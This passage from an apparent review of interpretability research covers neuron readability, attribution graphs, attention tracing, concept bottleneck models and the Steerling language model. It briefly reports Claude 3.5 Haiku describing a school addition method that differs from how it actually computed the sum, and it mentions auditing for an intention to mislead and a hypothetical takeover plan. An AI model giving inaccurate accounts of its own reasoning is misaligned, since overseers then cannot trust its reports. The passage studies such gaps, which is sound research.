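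This defence is sound but incomplete, because autoencoders used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in data sets by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe, without using an autoencoder. The headline and question-mark examples are also discoveries about texts, and a feature can be useful for studying texts even if the model that supplied the activations never uses it.

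Researchers continue to train autoencoders for new models. Neuronpedia, for example, lists sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Most attribution graphs are based on transcoders, related networks that predict a later layer's output instead of rebuilding their input.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, disputed that neurons are muddled. The newsletter thezvi quotes the essay at length. Cammarata had helped to create the view he disputed as a co-author of *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

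He now argues that this neuron detects V shapes, which are found in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because an explanation invented to cover cats and cars might have failed on them. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision of the essay, which states that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is their common feature.

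Cammarata's general explanation is that neurons branch out as they learn. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words beginning with "pr".

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

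thezvi warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI, as some coverage did. The older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. That is still a large rise from 1.7%, though some of it may come from a different standard for what counts as understood.

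Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters in cases like the "iy" neuron. Its history may explain why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron active still can't tell which of them is present, and someone who turns it up may get either.

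Arora and colleagues provide independent support for working with neurons directly. They found that the neurons in feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used them to trace computations. But sparsity doesn't guarantee readability, because a computation could run through a few neurons that each have several meanings.

Templeton and colleagues' 2024 results support the opposite view. For Claude 3 Opus, 100 random features were easier to explain, on average, than 100 random neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder's features were not simply copies of neurons. Cammarata would answer that the tools of 2024 were too weak to interpret neurons properly. A fairer comparison would use the same current tools to label the neurons and features of one model, then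 test both sets of labels on new texts.

Nanda also objects that even correct labels for every neuron might not fully explain a model, because neurons act in combination. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. The same applies to autoencoder features. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that knowing which features a model has does not show how it uses them, and that researchers would still have to find the circuits that connect them.

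## Attribution graphs: tracing the steps behind one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead a language model to one output token. Most of its nodes are features, and its edges measure how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Anthropic introduced the best-known version in two papers published together in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

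The graph describes a more readable stand-in that researchers train to imitate the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Drawing the graph is read-only, but researchers then test the hypothesis by intervening: they change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

### A stand-in for the feed-forward blocks

A feed-forward block has thousands of non-linear neurons, which makes it hard to tell how much a feature before the block contributes to a feature after it. Sparse autoencoders describe the activations before and after the block but not what the block does.

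A transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input, using a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tested this method on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as autoencoders.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

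a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature activations and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the feed-forward block. JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

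Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs simpler because their features write to many layers, and models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders replaced that chain with features in layer 1. In a comparison on a single prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

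The simplification can also hide part of how the model works. In the Copenhagen example, the longer graph showed the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the shorter graph left this out. If these features also reinforce each other in the model itself, the shorter graph is inaccurate.

### From the stand-in to a graph

When the stand-in runs on its own, its errors build up from layer to layer. Researchers therefore fit it to the original model separately for each prompt, and then draw the graph:

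1. They run the original model and record its attention weights and the divisors in its rescaling steps. The stand-in uses these numbers as constants.
2. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction. Each difference becomes an error node, which affects later nodes but has no explanation of its own.
3. They compute an edge between each node and every later node it can affect.
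4. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. They group features that play similar roles.

After the second step, the stand-in's output on this prompt is identical to the model's. The researchers forced this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

With attention and rescaling held constant, the path from one feature to the input of another is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

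A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and the direction (2, 1). An attention head copies half of this direction, (1, 0.5), to the last token, where a "Texas" feature has the encoder weights (1, 2). Then w is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the edge is 3 × 2 = 6. If a "state" feature adds 1.5 and an error node adds −0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 7. The incoming edges always add up to this total.

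Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Grouping features makes the graph readable. When the small model that Ameisen and colleagues used for testing completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers merged the three features into one "supernode". They did this by hand because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in the papers therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

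### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which promoted features that make the model say "Austin". The word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and these also promoted "Austin". The other route ran directly from the "Dallas" features to "Austin", bypassing the "Texas" features.

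The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly affected "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital.

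The researchers also replaced the intermediate step. They took a set of California features from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though places that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation. These results show that the intermediate step has enough influence to determine the answer, even though the shortcut exists.

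### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied the couplet in which Haiku rhymed "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which was later used to test natural language autoencoders. They expected the model to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The graph suggested that the model planned the rhyme before starting the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the word "like", through features active before comparisons, so the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it.

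To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature from another poem, making the change at one token position at a time. It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. When they let the model rewrite the whole line, the line's structure changed to suit the new ending. In 25 other poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the activated word in 70% of cases. For example, the model originally followed "There once was a bot named Claude" with "Whose responses were never flawed", but with "green" activated, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green".

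The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the others, or the model may not always plan.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" shows two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit from a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

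Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 one might expect from 6 + 6, so the features do not work as neatly as their labels suggest.

The "6 + 9" feature was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. Replacing the feature with one for "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model reuses the same addition feature in very different texts.

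The researchers could also check their labels for arithmetic features, which is rarely possible for other features, by measuring each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the features from ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken the "6 + 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, are probably even less reliable.

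### How closely the stand-in matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two in several ways:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token, without adding back the errors | Same on 50% of prompts |
| Influence of one feature on another in the graph, against the effect of ablating it in the model | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Direction of the change one layer after an intervention | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
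| The same, many layers later | Much worse, as errors compound |

The first figure comes from a test on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases do not inflate it. Both this figure and the cosine similarity are for an 18-layer research model, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The famous examples come from Haiku, where the error was 21.7%, so agreement may be worse there.

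Some tests of a graph are almost certain to succeed. If an edge leads directly from A to B, suppressing A will usually weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed attention weights as the graph. It is less certain that the effect will continue to C and to the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. By that standard, the output "Sacramento" is better evidence than the weakening of "Texas".

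The interventions were also coarse. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers used negative multiples of the features' normal values instead. They usually changed several features at once and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. However, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results, which guards against adjusting the explanation to match them.

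Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tested the method on how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, a mechanism that earlier work had already explained. It found interesting structure with little manual guidance, but also hints that the transcoder divides the computation differently from the model.

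One way to avoid this problem is to trace the model's own neurons, which requires no trained imitation of the feed-forward blocks. Arora and colleagues built a method that does this using gradients. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features and worse on their measures of graph quality, although they used a simple cutoff to decide which neurons counted as active. Choosing between the two partly means weighing how easily features can be labeled against the certainty that neurons are part of the model.

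### What the original graphs leave out

The most serious gap is that the original graphs don't explain attention. They show what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

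Error nodes can also hide the important steps. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. A safety researcher might most want an explanation for unusual prompts like this one, but transcoders are likely to do badly on text unlike their training data.

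The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it invents an answer requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

Finally, each graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a mechanism traced on one prompt may involve different features on another. They also calculated prompt-independent connections between features, but many of the strong ones joined features that were never active together in a large sample of text. Such connections probably have no effect on what the model does.

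### The circuit-tracer library

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on a high-end GPU for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Few people could have used the method if each had to train a transcoder first.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that works with transcoders others have already trained. The library draws and prunes a graph from a single prompt, lets users label and group the features, and changes features in the model to test the result. Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser.

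Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reported that *circuit-tracer* could handle models with 14 billion weights, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Its package page now lists models with up to 27 billion. For most of these models, including the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the package offers only transcoders that cover one layer each, so users get the longer chains that the cross-layer design was meant to avoid.

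*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the library to study planning, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used it to trace the features behind a probe's reading. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted the method to models that also process images.

### Adding attention to the graphs

A head's attention score depends on two activations: one at the token that is looking back (the query side) and one at the earlier token it might attend to (the key side). Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each activation into features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs:

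score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, b_j and v_j are those of a feature on the key side, and W_QK is a matrix computed from the head's weights. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers look at the pairs with the largest values.

This explained the "Aunt Sally" case as a two-stage process. At "Sally", some heads attended to the preceding title and marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" because it was marked as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching on the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model gave generic aunts' names instead. To do this, they had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated, as in the ablation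 experiments on self-repair.

In the question about the war, the attention heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice.

The method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the steps through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also doesn't automatically show why a head gave little attention to the other tokens, although more attention to one token leaves less for the rest.

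Other researchers have replaced the attention layers too. In February 2026, a team at Fudan University introduced "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with a large set of simpler, rarely active attention units, according to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, added graphs from these models to Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas example. Users can now see which pairs of features caused an attention unit to attend to a particular token. But each trained replacement adds errors. Kamath and colleagues had tried a different replacement for attention and set it aside because errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs.

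In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the interpretability tool. They retrained models with up to 7 billion weights to use only about 0.4% of their attention connections, without doing worse on the original training objective. The circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. These circuits explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

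An explanation based on one prompt may also miss most of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) re-examined a head that had helped Haiku answer the question about the war. The texts on which the head was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. It seemed to have a broader role, finding whichever earlier content the model was about to repeat, though the researchers were not fully convinced that this was a single behaviour.

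Another head, which earlier work had found to measure the width of lines, also linked the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs of features suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

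## Concept bottlenecks: models built to be read and corrected

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then bases its decision on those predictions. Its designers choose the concepts before training and build the model around them, whereas researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to find readable parts in a trained model.

### Concepts first, then the decision

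The idea is old, but end-to-end networks had overtaken the early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with a model in two parts:

ĉ = g(x), and then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns an image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f turns that list into the prediction ŷ. Since f receives nothing else, a person can edit a score and see how the prediction changes.

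Suppose a model grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 by adding half the score for joint narrowing to half the score for bone spurs. If g scores narrowing at 1 and spurs at 3, the grade is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. A radiologist who sees that the spur is only a flaw in the X-ray can set the spur score to 0, and the grade falls to 0.5.

Training requires examples labelled with both the true concepts c and the right answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them. Independent training teaches f from the true concepts, while sequential training teaches it from the predictions of an already trained g. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

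L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

The first term is the error in the final prediction, the second is the sum of the errors in the concept predictions, and λ sets the balance between them.

The researchers used about 36,000 knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, and about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error in the grade:

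| Model | X-ray error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck therefore did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. It also made the concepts easier to read. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9% of the attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3% wrong.

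### What corrections achieved

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but it took corrections to several groups of attributes to make a large difference.

The bird result is optimistic because the researchers assumed that experts make no mistakes and gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A "true" attribute therefore described the species rather than the individual bird.

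The independent model gained the most from corrections because its f had learned from true concepts. One joint model got slightly worse after its concepts were corrected. The researchers had set λ so low that the concept labels had little influence on training, so the concept scores no longer meant quite what their names suggested. A layer of named concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting them will improve a model's predictions.

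A correction also changes only the model's predictions. If swelling usually accompanies arthritis, correcting the swelling score may improve the predicted grade, but this doesn't mean that swelling causes arthritis.

### Leakage: when a score means more than its name

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The true concept value is 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. But g might give 0.95 to one species and 0.85 to the other. Both scores count as correct predictions of black wings, and f can use the difference to identify the species.

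*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the predicted scores add about the answer once the true concepts are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and the score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. If someone corrects both scores to 1, the model can no longer distinguish the species.

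Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage can also occur without joint training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that researchers found it in sequential models, whose g never trains on the final answer.

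One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before f receives it. This removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that binary concepts still leak, though less. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses another remedy, which is to train each concept's representation to keep everything about that concept and nothing else.

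A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one, ECBM, scored almost zero for leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Blocking all leakage can lower accuracy, because people rarely know every relevant concept in advance. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independent model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra units, which could encode any other information in the image, identified 73.3%.

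Extra units can make corrections useless, since f may learn to ignore the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to add a loss for the prediction the model makes after every concept has its true value:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

With a strong weight on this loss, the model with 500 extra units improved steadily as concepts were corrected. It also predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, compared with 2.0 when the extra-unit model was trained without the loss.

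This is good evidence that a leaky model can still respond properly to corrections. It is weaker evidence that people can understand such a model, because the 22 scores don't show where the extra accuracy comes from. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a model without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate. That reply is fair as long as the hidden information is legitimate. The extra units could also carry a shortcut, such as the background of the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this risk as real but common to all neural networks.

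### Steerling: a language model with named concepts

Writing text involves far more concepts than grading a knee, and nobody can list them all by hand. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August, describes how the company built it. Steerling is a diffusion model. It starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in step by step, in any order.

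To get a list of concepts, the team had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 named concepts. A smaller model then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

Steerling's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

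h = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σ k_i K_i

Each named concept i has a learned direction K_i and an activation k_i between 0 and 1. The vector û is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Since the unembedding is linear, the logit of a token y with unembedding vector W_y splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose h = (3, 2) and the only active named concept is "rental law", with activation 0.9 and direction (2, 0), so it contributes (1.8, 0) to h. If the unnamed concepts contribute (1, 1.5), the remainder is (0.2, 0.5). For the token "lease", with W_y = (1, 0.4), "rental law" adds 1.8 to the logit, the unnamed concepts add 1.6 and the remainder adds 0.4, for a total of 3.8. Removing "rental law" from this sum lowers the logit by exactly 1.8.

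Because the remainder ε is defined as everything the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original h, so no information is blocked and the design barely acts as a bottleneck. The team tried leaving ε out of a smaller model, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. They kept ε but randomly dropped it during training so that the model would rely on it less.

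After the main training stages, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the logits. Because it includes both kinds, this figure can be high even if the named concepts contribute little. In the "lease" example it would be 89%, but the named concept supplies only 47%.

### Three kinds of attribution

For each passage it writes, Steerling offers three explanations:

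- **Concepts.** The contributions to the logits, added up over the passage, show which concepts favoured the chosen words.
- **Input.** Integrated gradients score the words of the prompt against a baseline of mask tokens, which Steerling saw throughout training.
- **Training data.** A search returns the training passages most similar to the output.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the last of these as tracing tokens to the training data. The later paper claims only similarity, and a passage may resemble the output without having influenced it.

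The names seem reasonable. In a small study, people saw the words most typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings test only whether a name fits the labelled text. A language model checked whether Steerling's direction for the concept has the same meaning by comparing each name with the tokens the direction promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

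### Steering with the same directions

To steer Steerling, an operator scales a concept's own direction K_c to a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the masked positions, from a certain layer onwards. The operator doesn't need to estimate a direction from contrasting examples. To suppress a concept, the operator subtracts the direction and also lowers the logits of the tokens it promotes. The operator must not adjust the logits of tokens that the direction opposes, because otherwise suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" makes unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely.

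*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit. Steerling normally suggests legal action and a lawyer, and its "tenant-landlord legal relations" concept is active. Suppressing that concept is meant to keep the subject out of the reply.

For the August paper, a language model judged text steered towards 72 random concepts, with scores from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

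| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The team attributes this to never having added a direction during training.

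They therefore included four short sessions in the next training stage. In these sessions, they added concept directions and trained the model to activate the concept and favour words typical of it. The final combined score roughly matched what prompting had achieved on the earlier version. In a shorter trial, the sessions mainly improved text quality, from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Good control required separate training in addition to the built-in directions.

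### The price in quality

On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The other three models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap with Llama 3 8B was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests and Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4%.

These comparisons can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, since the models also differ in data and design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares models trained with and without the concept module, and concludes that the module reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The result is encouraging, but all the paired models were smaller than Steerling, so the reduction at 8 billion weights is an extrapolation.

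Choosing concepts in advance has another drawback, which benchmarks don't measure. Steerling's concepts reflect its training text (38% are in science), and most describe topics. An auditor looking for something outside the list, such as an intention to mislead, would have to search the unnamed concepts, much as they would search features found after training.

### What the shared parts guarantee

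In both kinds of model, the numbers that explain a decision are also inputs to it. A radiologist can read the bone-spur score and correct it. In Steerling, k_i and K_i appear in the formula for the logit, so someone who changes k_i in the concept module can calculate exactly how that logit will change, whereas a probe doesn't guarantee that the effect of an edit can be predicted.

The guarantee covers only the last step, not how the transformer layers computed k_i. It also doesn't cover the usual way of steering Steerling, which changes earlier layers and so passes through non-linear computation. And it doesn't ensure that a concept's name is accurate. If the "sports" concept also encodes gender, its calculated contribution to the logit is still correct, but a reader will wrongly attribute all of it to sports.

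Steerling's training includes two defences against this leakage. For much of pretraining, the true concepts often replace the predicted ones, which leaves less room for the predictions to carry other information. When the team phased this out early in a smaller model, the score for how well concept names matched the tokens they promoted stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7. A separate penalty discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but it detects only linear relations, and the measured overlap rose from 1.546 to 2.863 after instruction training.

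Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them while the model runs. If the unnamed concepts or the remainder contain the same information as the suppressed concepts, the model may still be able to use it.

An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It tested Steerling and an ordinary Qwen model on medical tasks, and its full title states that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors". However, it describes all of Steerling's named concepts as medical, while Guide Labs classes only 8% of them under medicine. A radiologist who corrects a model's reading of a bone spur is using a concept that doctors use to grade the disease, but a general list of topics may contain nothing so closely tied to the error.

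## Does a method that explains well also steer well?

Direct comparisons show that how well a method explains a model is only loosely related to how well it steers the model. Researchers often present the same method as a way to do both, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but some of the best methods for detecting a concept are among the worst for bringing it into a model's text. A written instruction in the prompt is still very hard to outperform at steering.

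### Four methods in one scheme

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes by fitting them into one scheme:

1. Encode the activation x as a list of readable scores, z, with one score per token, feature or labelled concept.
2. Edit the list by setting the chosen score to z′ᵢ = α·max(z).
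3. Decode the edited list into a new activation, x̂′, and let the model continue from it.

Suppose a lens gives "coffee" a score of 2 and its highest-scoring token a score of 10. With α = 1.5, the edit raises "coffee" to 1.5 × 10 = 15, making it the highest-scoring token. Autoencoders already have a decoder, but the researchers had to build one for the lenses from a pseudo-inverse, which approximately undoes a matrix that has no exact inverse. For probes, they added the probe's weight vector to the activation, as with a steering vector.

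The test used ten topics, such as chess, coffee, snow and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. To compare methods fairly, the researchers measured the size of each edit relative to the activation, ‖x̂′ − x‖/‖x‖.

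The logit lens and tuned lens generally did best across the four models tested (GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B), but on Gemma 2 2B they did not beat ReFT-r1, which trains one vector to both detect and promote a concept. When the text stayed close to normal coherence, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. One autoencoder edit for yoga produced "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree."

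Simply asking the model to talk about the topic did better than every intervention on the three models where the researchers could try it. (GPT-2 small had no training in following instructions.)

The probes had classified their training and test texts with 100% accuracy for every topic and model, so their poor steering was not due to poor detection. The task was easy for the lenses because each topic was a word or short phrase, and a lens is built from the model's vocabulary. The logit lens could not be used for a harder task, making the model answer in French, because no token stands for that behaviour. Prompting did particularly well on that task.

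### AxBench: detection and steering side by side

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested far more concepts, with 500 per setting drawn from the labels of autoencoder features. It used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and tested whether each method could detect a concept in new text and make the model include it in answers to ordinary instructions.

A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

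score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

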